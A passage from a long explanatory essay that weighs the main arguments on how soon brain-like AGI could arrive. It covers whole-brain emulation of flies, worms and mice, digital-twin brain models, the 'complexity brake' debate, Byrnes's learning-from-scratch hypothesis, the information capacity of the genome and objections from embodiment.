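The calculation also leaves out a lot. The images would take up at least a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), so storing a single copy would add at least $10 billion if storage cost $10 per terabyte. The barcodes work only if living neurons make the proteins, which is far easier to arrange in a laboratory mouse than in a human donor. Most importantly, even $300 billion would pay only for a map, not for recordings of activity, the animal research needed to interpret the map, the computer, or the failed attempts that would probably come before a working model.

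### What the fly model can do

To turn a map into a model, researchers have to decide how each neuron works. Philip Shiu and colleagues made very simple choices for the fruit fly in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Their model covers more than 127,000 neurons and treats each one as a single point with a voltage V. Inputs push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input,

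where τ sets how fast the leak is. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, its voltage resets, and the neurons it connects to receive an input. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by one constant that is the same for the whole brain. The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others.

The team then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity spread to neurons that real flies use to start feeding. The team confirmed some of the model's predictions by using light to switch on the same neurons in living flies. The model also gave good results for the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

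This is probably the best evidence so far that a copy can leave out most of the biology. The model has no hormones, neuropeptides or realistic cell shapes, and its builders did not fit each synapse to recordings. But feeding and grooming are quick reactions in which a signal from the senses travels through a few layers of neurons to the muscles. Courtship, learning and sleep depend much more on slow chemical signals and on changes at synapses. The model can't learn, because its synapses never change.

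In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, connected this model to a virtual fly body and presented the result as an embodied emulation. In the company's video the fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. One objection is that much of this behaviour may not come from the brain model. Eon used NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had developed. Schons, writing before Eon's announcement, said that this body could already walk and groom using control methods its designers had built. Shiu's model is also based on a map of the brain alone, without the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate the legs. The brain model may have determined when the fly walked, but the leg movements had to be coordinated by something else.

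A simple control that would help settle this is to shuffle the connections in the brain model. If the fly still walked convincingly, its walking would be very weak evidence about the connectome. A better demonstration would use the newer map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, so that the copied neurons themselves had to move the legs.

The zebrafish larva may prove a better test than the fly because researchers can record activity in most of its brain. Schons describes ZAPBench, a public benchmark that measures how well models predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. Researchers are also tracing the wiring of that fish's brain. When they finish, they will have activity and wiring from the same animal and can check directly how well one predicts the other.

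### The worm objection

The best-known argument against emulation is about the roundworm *C. elegans*. John White and colleagues published a wiring map of its 302 neurons in 1986, and any laptop can run a model that small. Yet after forty years nobody has produced a digital worm that behaves like a real one, so it seems absurd to plan to emulate a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons.

Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been building a digital worm since 2011. Their model wriggles, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm can't react to its surroundings. In BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, signals travel both ways. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a simulated chemical roughly as a real worm does, but it does little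 else. Schons is optimistic about emulation but finds today's models disappointing, writing that "even the worm can't really crawl".

The usual reply is that scientists have had the map since 1986 but not the other measurements. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, but not how strong they are or, in many cases, whether they excite or inhibit. The BAAIWorm team could check its model neurons against electrical recordings for only five cells. It grouped the rest with similar cells, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled recordings from real worms. Many different settings could produce that resemblance, as with other models fitted to passive recordings.

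Direct measurements suggest that the missing information matters. In a study published in 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons in living worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because worm neurons also release neuropeptides, which reach cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Worms have more than 300 of these molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found none of them in the simulations they examined.

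The recordings are also limited. One of the largest sets covers about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames per second and with only half the neurons. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how quickly predictions improved with more data, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from around 8,400 worms, a large number but possible for a well-funded laboratory.

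Nobody has made that kind of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and at most 5,000 in neighbouring fields, even on a generous count. They say they hope to attract more people and money, so they have a motive to blame slow progress on a lack of data. But the gaps they list are real, and sceptics could check them.

The reply works against the strongest version of the worm objection. Forty years of failure would be strong evidence against emulation if researchers had measured the worm properly and still couldn't copy it, but they haven't measured it properly. However, accepting the reply means accepting that a complete wiring diagram is not enough, even for the simplest nervous system that anyone has mapped. Researchers can respond by recording more activity in the worm, but they mostly can't do this in mammals. Anyone who uses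 the reply to defend human emulation therefore also needs rules for deriving activity from anatomy, and those don't exist yet.

The worm may also be a misleading test case. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signalling outside synapses. The fly model worked better with a much simpler approach, which suggests that difficulty doesn't simply rise with the number of neurons. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to every other, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. If someone does this and the digital worm still fails, the objection will be much harder to answer.

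### Simulations the size of a mammal's brain

Projects to simulate mammalian brains began before most of the data they need had been collected. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed digital rodent brain. In 2009 he said a human brain could be simulated within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with related goals and about €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. After a reorganisation, it moved towards building shared tools and databases.

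Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The project's published models include one with 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2% of a rat brain. Nobody had traced most of the wiring, so Blue Brain's builders had to infer it from statistics about which kinds of cells tend to connect, and more computing power would not have supplied the missing data.

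The same is true of more recent and much larger simulations. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The neurons were fairly detailed, with separate compartments for different parts of the cell. But the simulation represents a plausible mouse cortex rather than a particular mouse's. The largest piece of mouse cortex with a dense wiring map is one cubic millimetre, so the team had to generate most of the connections from general data on cell types and on links between regions.

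In 2024, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They used an MRI scan of Feng's own brain to guide how they connected the neurons. Schons notes in the Asimov Press essay that the scan's resolution was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and that the team gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The brain scan they predicted from the model's spikes correlated moderately with Feng's real scans.

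The Fudan model took ten hours to compute five minutes of brain activity, so it ran 120 times slower than a brain. An emulated scientist at that speed would need 120 years to do a year's work. Running many copies in parallel wouldn't help much with a problem that one person has to think through step by step.

Computing power is still the easiest requirement to meet. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10^19 calculations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory. That lies between the two estimates from the 2008 roadmap. A leading GPU of 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 3,500 to 10,400 of them. AI companies already run much larger clusters. The harder engineering problem is moving spikes between thousands of chips fast enough, because a neuron on one chip may connect to cells on many others.

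These estimates are very uncertain, even for the mouse. The first edition of the same report put a mouse brain at about 10^14 calculations per second, while the web edition gives 5–10 × 10^15, 50 to 100 times as many. Modelling neurons in more detail would raise the estimates further. Schons writes that a single neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which would mean more than four quadrillion for a human brain. A large computer could store that many, but nobody knows how to measure them.

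### Digital twins and the limits of measurement

Some laboratories now record a brain's activity and train a neural network to predict it, instead of building the network from a map. They often call the result a digital twin or a foundation model of the brain.

The most impressive example so far models the mouse visual cortex. Andreas Tolias and colleagues showed mice hours of action films, recorded the activity of their neurons, and used the recordings to train a "digital twin", a network that predicts how the cells would respond (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*). According to Stanford Medicine (2025), one mouse's twin could also predict the types and locations of thousands of the mouse's neurons and the connections between them. The team checked these predictions against an electron microscope map of the same mouse's visual cortex. The map came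 from the MICrONS project, which reconstructed about 200,000 cells, by the Allen Institute's count.

So a network trained only on activity had learned some information about anatomy. This is encouraging for emulation because it shows that structure and function constrain each other. But it doesn't yet show how to predict activity from anatomy, which emulators would need to do for a large brain. The twin also models only the brain's responses to what the mouse sees, and researchers could build it only because they could record from individual mouse neurons.

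The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026, aims to do something similar for people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

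The volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. A powerful MRI scanner will show where blood flow changes, to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors will show when brain activity changes, to within about a millisecond. The team's central hypothesis is that a model that has to match both kinds of data and the volunteers' behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than either instrument can, which Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls the "super-resolution" hypothesis. The detail might even rival that of recordings from inside the skull.

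The Transmitter notes questions about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. One reason for doubt is that these instruments average the activity of many neurons. By Schons's estimate, a cubic millimetre in an ordinary MRI scan combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Enormous numbers of firing patterns would produce the same signal. Timing data and behaviour rule out some of them, and regularities that all brains share might rule out more, but nobody has shown that these constraints would be enough to work out what single cells are doing. The project plans to test its model on data held back from training. That will show whether the model predicts scans well, but not whether the detail it adds below the scanner's resolution is correct. Checking that detail would require comparing it with recordings from electrodes in human brains,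 which sample very few cells.

Neuroscientists are also divided over how much such models would explain. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes their question as whether AI models that predict brain activity will help to explain how the brain works. Someone who only wants AGI may not need an explanation, but the models would still have to predict accurately in situations unlike their training data, since much of an AGI's work would involve problems that none of the volunteers had faced in a scanner.

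Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick says in the university's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* that the useful question is now how much of an individual living brain anyone can observe, rather than how many brain cells a computer can simulate. In a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose grading models by the measurements behind them. On that scale, the Fudan simulation would rank low despite its 86 billion neurons, and a careful model of a worm could rank above it.

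The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises the review by Zhang and colleagues, who expect digital twins of human brains to combine very detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits elsewhere, and MRI scans of the whole brain. They don't expect a complete map of every synapse in a living person. A twin built this way would reflect the person's large-scale brain structure, but its fine detail would be generic.

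That might be good enough for medicine. For AGI, the review's standard is stricter than necessary in one way. A digital twin has to be updated as a living person changes, but an emulation could start from a single preserved brain without later updates, so researchers could use destructive methods and take years over the scan. But the generic wiring is a bigger problem for AGI than for medicine, because statistics about typical circuits would probably leave out most of what an adult has learned. Even if the generic parts worked, the result would still have to be taught, like a newly built brain-like AGI.

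## The argument that the brain is too complicated to reverse-engineer

Engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, but to reverse-engineer it they would have to find out how it learns and thinks. Many people expect this to take a very long time. Anatomists began drawing individual neurons in the nineteenth century, and thousands of laboratories have studied neurons since, but nobody can yet explain in any detail how a person follows a conversation or plans a journey. If understanding comes this slowly, brain-like AGI might well be a century away.

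Research on tiny circuits seems to support this. About 30 neurons control the rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach, and biologists have known for decades how they connect. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tried roughly 20 million versions of a simplified model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like a real animal's. So biologists can't tell from the wiring and the behaviour alone how a particular lobster's circuit works, and a human brain has nearly three billion times as many neurons.

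### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the argument was a reply to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 machines would surpass human abilities so far that nobody could foresee what came next, an event he called the singularity. He based this on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves exponentially. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

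Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who also founded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that faster computers would not be enough without the right software, and that writing it would take a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They doubted that such understanding grows exponentially, because as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. They called this the "complexity brake". They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

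AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks Allen's argument into premises. The software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought duplication would also require knowing how the brain's parts behave, and that AI research was too far from success to build an equivalent by 2045. He also pointed out that breakthroughs in neuroscience arrive irregularly, and one of his examples was the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after heavy use.

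Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested. If every circuit were unique, he wrote, describing the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, and that much of its remaining complexity comes from learning.

AI Impacts found too little evidence in Allen's article to judge whether progress was too slow. We can't predict when a slow field will reach a distant goal unless we can measure both its speed and the distance left. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil, who could measure the speed of chips but not progress in understanding the brain.

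A more recent article from the software research company Galois, *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, lists complications including the great variety of neurons, connections that grow and wither with experience, glial cells that take part in learning, and several memory systems that work in parallel beneath the cortex. Some of its details are unreliable. It mentions 50 types of interneuron in a visual area called V1, but its reference list points to a study of spinal cord neurons that biologists also call V1. It also says that glia outnumber neurons three to one, while direct counts put the ratio close to one to one. Still, nobody disputes that brains contain far more kinds of parts than artificial neural networks do, but experts disagree about how many of those kinds an AGI would need.

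### A neuroscientist's methods on a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether neuroscientists lack understanding of the brain only because they lack data. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had already photographed its circuits and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours. Unlike neuroscientists, they could record every part at every moment with no noise.

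First they removed transistors one at a time, much as neurologists learn about brain areas from patients with injuries. About 1,560 of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any of them. The few hundred others mattered for only one or two games. Each of these does a tiny step of processing that one program happens to need and another doesn't, but someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

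They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, as a physiologist might look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found some, but these had no direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked rather like brain waves. A statistical method for reducing thousands of signals to a few patterns did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of this revealed that the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that decode instructions.

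The experiment is good evidence that complete recordings and standard analyses may not be enough to find an algorithm, but weaker evidence that nobody could find one. Jonas and Kording used only three games, whereas an experimenter with a hypothesis could have written small programs to test it. A chip also differs from a brain in many ways, and some of these, such as its designers' preference for tidy modules, should make the chip easier to understand.

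Engineers can reverse-engineer chips because they know what a processor is for and can look for the parts it ought to have, such as an adder. A programmer who knows the 6502 processor's 56 kinds of instruction can emulate it without simulating any transistors. Neuroscientists who start with ideas about which learning algorithms could work may have a similar advantage, though they have no manual to check their answers against.

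### What an AGI builder could leave out

Byrnes agrees that understanding the whole brain might take centuries, but he gives three reasons for thinking that building brain-like AGI takes much less than that.

One of Byrnes's arguments is that an algorithm is simpler than its physical implementation. The lobster's stomach circuit works in a very complicated way, but it only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. This example favours Byrnes because biologists already know what the circuit is for. Nobody can yet describe the function of a piece of cortex precisely enough for a programmer to replace it. Until someone can, it is hard to tell which biological details matter.

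A learning algorithm is also simpler than the trained model it produces. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes points to pictures showing what individual units in an image-recognition network respond to. The pictures are bewilderingly varied, but a comparatively simple training procedure produced that variety. If the cortex works the same way, much of what physiologists measure in an adult animal is learned content. They could keep discovering complexity for decades, as Allen and Greaves expected, without the learning algorithm turning out to be more complicated.

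He adds that humans invented quantum mechanics, which was unlike anything our ancestors had to deal with. He can imagine a learning algorithm doing this if it relies on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things, but he can't imagine a huge collection of special-purpose tricks doing it. This is a good reason to think the brain has some general way of learning. But people might also have reached quantum mechanics by combining and stretching abilities that evolved for language, number, space and tools, in which case someone building AGI might need to reproduce many of those abilities too.

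Finally, Byrnes argues that much of the brain is unnecessary for intelligence. For example, an AGI doesn't need to control the muscles that contract when a person vomits, and it probably doesn't need a fear of spiders or a sense of smell. How much this reduces the work of reverse-engineering depends on which parts of the brain learn and which have their functions built in.

### Learning from scratch

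Byrnes says that a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its outputs initially help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He compares this to a memory system, which is no use for recalling events until it has stored some. He hypothesizes that the cortex learns from scratch, as do the striatum, which helps to select actions, and the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Together these make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

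Under this hypothesis, the learning rules would be innate, as would the large-scale wiring and the settings that determine how quickly each area learns and when, so it differs from the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would satisfy his definition. So even if the hypothesis is true, the cortex might be hard to reverse-engineer.

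If the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce anything useful that newborn babies do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and begins to do so only gradually over the first year and beyond. They also think researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

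Such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their own tongues at anything interesting. By three months a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn. Learning can even begin in the womb. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens already preferred lines at particular angles, although the kittens had never seen patterns. This preference could be innate, but the cortex could also have learned it from waves of activity that biologists have since found sweeping across the retina before the eyes open. Because learning before birth counts as learning from scratch, the hypothesis is difficult to refute with observations of newborns alone.

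Byrnes also points to a step called pattern separation, in which large numbers of small neurons combine incoming signals in many different ways. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of these neurons. Their connections seem to be partly random, and even genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the equivalent part of their brains. If the connections are random, the neurons that receive the combined signals can't have innate instructions for using them, so they have to learn. This argument is strong wherever the connections are random, but Byrnes says he isn't sure about the evidence in vertebrates, and only some areas of the cortex have such a step.

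His confidence comes mainly from having spent years trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience on the assumption that these regions learn from scratch. He thinks the explanations have turned out very well. Other people have less reason to be persuaded by this, because a flexible theory can often produce satisfying explanations after the fact.

### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

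Reverse-engineering the brain would take much less work if every part of the cortex learned in roughly the same way, because researchers who understood one part would be well on their way to understanding the rest. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed something like this idea, now known as cortical uniformity, in 1978.

Much of the evidence is anatomical. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, with similar kinds of neurons and connections in areas that do very different things. Older kinds of cortex have fewer layers, but Byrnes notes that the transition between the two kinds is gradual. He would expect this if both ran variations on one algorithm, since it is hard to see how two unrelated algorithms could blend and still work at every step in between.

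Experiments also show that cortical areas can take on functions they don't normally have. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the animals could use it to detect light. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and temporarily disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

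If the cortex used the same algorithm everywhere, it would also have to learn most of what it does. One area could recognise faces and another plan sentences only if they received different inputs and learned different things from them.

But the rewired ferrets had less orderly maps in their auditory cortex than ordinary ferrets have in their visual cortex, and they saw less sharply with it. Genes begin to mark out cortical areas before signals arrive from the senses. A widely used 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues divides each side of the human cortex into 180 areas. Byrnes regards such differences as different settings of one algorithm. He may be right, but if the settings vary enough, sharing one algorithm doesn't save researchers much work. He thinks uniformity is basically right but says his case against a long timeline doesn't depend on it.

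### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), Byrnes calls the brain regions that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps regulate hunger, temperature and hormones. The Steering Subsystem contains inborn reactions and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. In his simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's brainstem rewards high social status, so similar learning algorithms produce very different animals.

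This would explain why mammals process what they see in both the brainstem and the visual cortex. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes can build a detector for this shape in the brainstem and wire it to the muscles for running. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes couldn't do the same there, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will come to represent an approaching bird.

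The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone endorses this view in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. Byrnes finds it hard to say how many neuroscientists agree, because few ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

Byrnes thinks researchers would need to reproduce only a small part of the Steering Subsystem to build an AGI. He suggests including a curiosity drive, some signals that help to organise the learning regions, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech. He thinks social instincts are optional, because some people with very unusual social instincts still master science and carry out elaborate plans. But he doesn't claim the list is complete. If the brainstem gives babies a long series of well-timed lessons that nobody has noticed, an AGI without them might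 learn much less than a child does.

### People with missing parts of the brain

Byrnes cites people without a cerebellum who live independently and hold jobs as evidence that much of the brain is unnecessary for AGI. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

The clinical reports support him, with qualifications. In 2014, Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and was found to have no cerebellum. She was married and had a daughter. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and other people could not understand her speech until she was about six. As an adult, she still had an unsteady walk and slightly slurred speech. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann and others have found problems with planning, spatial reasoning, language and control of emotions in people whose cerebellum is damaged or malformed.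 Other people born without a cerebellum have much more severe disabilities, but many of them have other abnormalities that could be responsible.

People can also manage with only half of the cortex. In 2009 Lars Muckli and colleagues described a ten-year-old girl whose right hemisphere had failed to develop before birth. She had some weakness on her left side but went to school, and her left hemisphere had organised itself to handle both sides of her field of view. The outcome is usually worse when surgeons remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Patients lose half of their field of view and have lasting weakness on one side of the body, and many have learning difficulties, though these may come partly from the epilepsy. In a 2022 paper, Michael Granovetter and colleagues reported that 40 such patients recognised words and faces with more than 80% accuracy on average, whichever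 hemisphere they had left, but did worse than people with both.

So human-level intelligence doesn't require a whole brain. But a missing hemisphere is weak evidence of how complicated the algorithm is, because the remaining hemisphere has nearly all the same kinds of areas and cells. Similarly, a data centre may still work after losing half its servers, but the software on the rest is as complicated as before. The cerebellum is the better example, because a person born without one lacks a distinctive kind of circuit.

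Without a cortex, the results are very different. In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. In 2007, Björn Merker described several affected children as awake, responsive and able to show pleasure, but they don't learn to speak. This fits the view that the brainstem provides basic reactions and the cortex is essential for general intelligence. The brainstem and hypothalamus can't be tested in the same way, because people don't survive without them.

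### The case for innate structure

Many psychologists think much of the mind is innate. Steven Pinker argues in *The Blank Slate* that evolution gave people specialised mental systems for tasks such as learning language and understanding other people. If the cortex contains dozens of these systems, each with its own design, reverse engineers may have to work them out one by one.

Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues made a related argument about AI in a 2017 article. They wrote that children learn quickly because from early on they have something like an intuitive theory of objects and of other people's minds. Infants a few months old look longer at events that seem physically impossible, such as a solid object passing through another. Tenenbaum and colleagues left open how much of this is innate and how much infants learn very early, a question to which Byrnes's four million seconds are also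 relevant.

Experimenters can control the experience of animals much more strictly. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving dots. The chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved randomly, although they had never seen anything move. Chicks must therefore have some innate knowledge about animals. The experiment doesn't show which part of the brain contains this knowledge, but an obvious candidate is the chick's equivalent of the brainstem circuit that mice use to detect birds.

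The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the broadest case for innateness in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than clever learning, noting that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. In his view, the genome contains compact rules for wiring a brain that already works well, and AI researchers should look for similar rules. Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem in this respect. That's a fair objection to the examples, since spiders have no cortex, but it doesn't show that the human cortex lacks such innate wiring.

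In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cells from human brains by which genes were active in them, and found over 3,000 types. Zizhen Yao and colleagues found about 5,300 in the mouse brain, with relatively few in the cortex and cerebellum and many closely related ones in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The totals seem to support the complexity argument, but Byrnes's theory predicts roughly the pattern found in the mouse, because inborn reactions need many specialised circuits and a general learning algorithm may not.

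The fit isn't proof, because two cells with the same active genes may do different jobs if they connect to different partners, and cells of different types may do the same job. The proportions of cell types also vary across the human cortex, and the main visual area has some types of its own. Even so, anyone who bases the complexity argument on the number of cell types should consider that most of the variety is in regions that Byrnes thinks an AGI could mostly do without.

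### How much the genome can hold

The genome puts an upper limit on how much of the brain's design can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can carry at most two bits of information:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

A list of a brain's connections would be much larger. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list that named the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would need

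10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes.

That is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, 16,000 times what the genome can hold. So the genome can't list the connections and can only contain rules for growing them. Chance, the environment and learning must account for the rest.

The part of the genome that matters is probably much smaller. According to The NESS (2010), Kurzweil put it at about 50 million bytes after compression, and in his reply to Allen he assigned half of that to the brain. Ordinary lossless compression doesn't shrink the genome nearly that far. But in 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the human genome, or about 64 of its 775 megabytes, so Kurzweil's figure may be roughly right, though not because of compression.

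Sixty-four megabytes still leaves room for a very complicated algorithm. At 40 characters per line, it would hold 1.6 million lines of code. A programmer can write the core of a program that trains an LLM in a few hundred lines, using existing software libraries for the arithmetic. The human learning algorithm could be that short or thousands of times longer, and we can't tell which from the size of the genome.

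A short set of rules can produce useful wiring as well as a learning algorithm, so the limit doesn't show that the cortex learns from scratch either. In 2024 Zador and colleagues compressed the connections of artificial neural networks into a much smaller artificial "genome". The networks they rebuilt from it performed well on simple image-recognition tasks before any further training.

A short algorithm can also be very hard to find. The key that protects an encrypted file may be only 32 bytes long, and nobody can guess it. Researchers have many more clues about the brain's algorithm, but they can't read it directly from DNA, because genes build a brain through a long series of interactions among proteins and cells. The NESS reports that Kurzweil and his critic P. Z. Myers, a biologist, agreed that scientists have to study the brain itself to reverse-engineer it.

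### From complexity to a date

Being confident that brain-like AGI is at least a century away requires good reason to think that the parts of the brain an AGI needs are complicated, not just the brain as a whole, and that researchers will keep failing to understand them. Byrnes's replies make both claims doubtful. Even if many cortical functions turned out to be innate, AI developers might be able to replace some of them with more training data, though the AI would then learn less efficiently than a child.

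Past failure is also a weaker guide than it seems. Suppose that people have been trying to find the brain's algorithms for 80 years, since about the time of the first mathematical models of neurons. A crude way to forecast from this fact alone is to assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of the project and its success. The chance of success within the next t years is then

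t ÷ (80 + t).

This gives a 20% chance of success in the next 20 years and 56% in the next hundred. The assumption is too simple to trust, because it leaves out improvements in tools and everything researchers have learned. But even taken alone, the 80 years of failure would not justify ruling out success within two decades.

To estimate when brain-like AGI will arrive from Byrnes's replies, a forecaster would also need to know how long the learning algorithm is, how much of it researchers already have, and how they would recognise the missing parts. Byrnes says that understanding the learning regions well enough could take 5, 20 or 100 years. He thinks the necessary parts of the Steering Subsystem may be fairly easy to work out, and expects scaling up, debugging and training to add only a couple of years. When he has to be specific, he guesses in *Two subsystems* that *superintelligent*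 brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take less time or more.

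## The argument that intelligence needs a body and a society

Copying the brain and reverse-engineering it both assume that human intelligence is mostly in the brain. Some cognitive scientists and roboticists think intelligence depends instead on a larger system that includes the rest of the body, the physical surroundings and other people, and that a brain-like program on a server would lack most of it.

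This objection combines several claims that need different evidence:

- Intelligence cannot *develop* without a body, because a mind has to learn by moving about and handling things.
- Intelligence cannot *operate* without a body, so even an adult's mind would fail if it lost its connection to one.
- People achieve what they do as societies, and a single brain, real or artificial, would achieve very little.

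An adult who becomes paralysed can show whether thinking continues without movement, but not whether it would have developed without movement, because she learned to think before she was paralysed.

### Learning through a body

In the best-known experiment on development, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a table, and to avoid a steep drop. The passengers didn't, because what they saw had no connection to their own movements. But they caught up within days once they could walk around in the light, and the skill they had lacked, guiding movement by sight, is very different from reasoning.

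Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch discussed this experiment in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). The book launched enactivism, the view that living things make sense of the world by acting to stay alive, rather than by building an inner picture of a ready-made world. Rodney Brooks, an engineer, reached a related view. In the 1980s he built robots that wandered around and avoided obstacles without a central model of their surroundings. He argued that evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than to produce reasoning, so reasoning is probably fairly simple once the rest exists.

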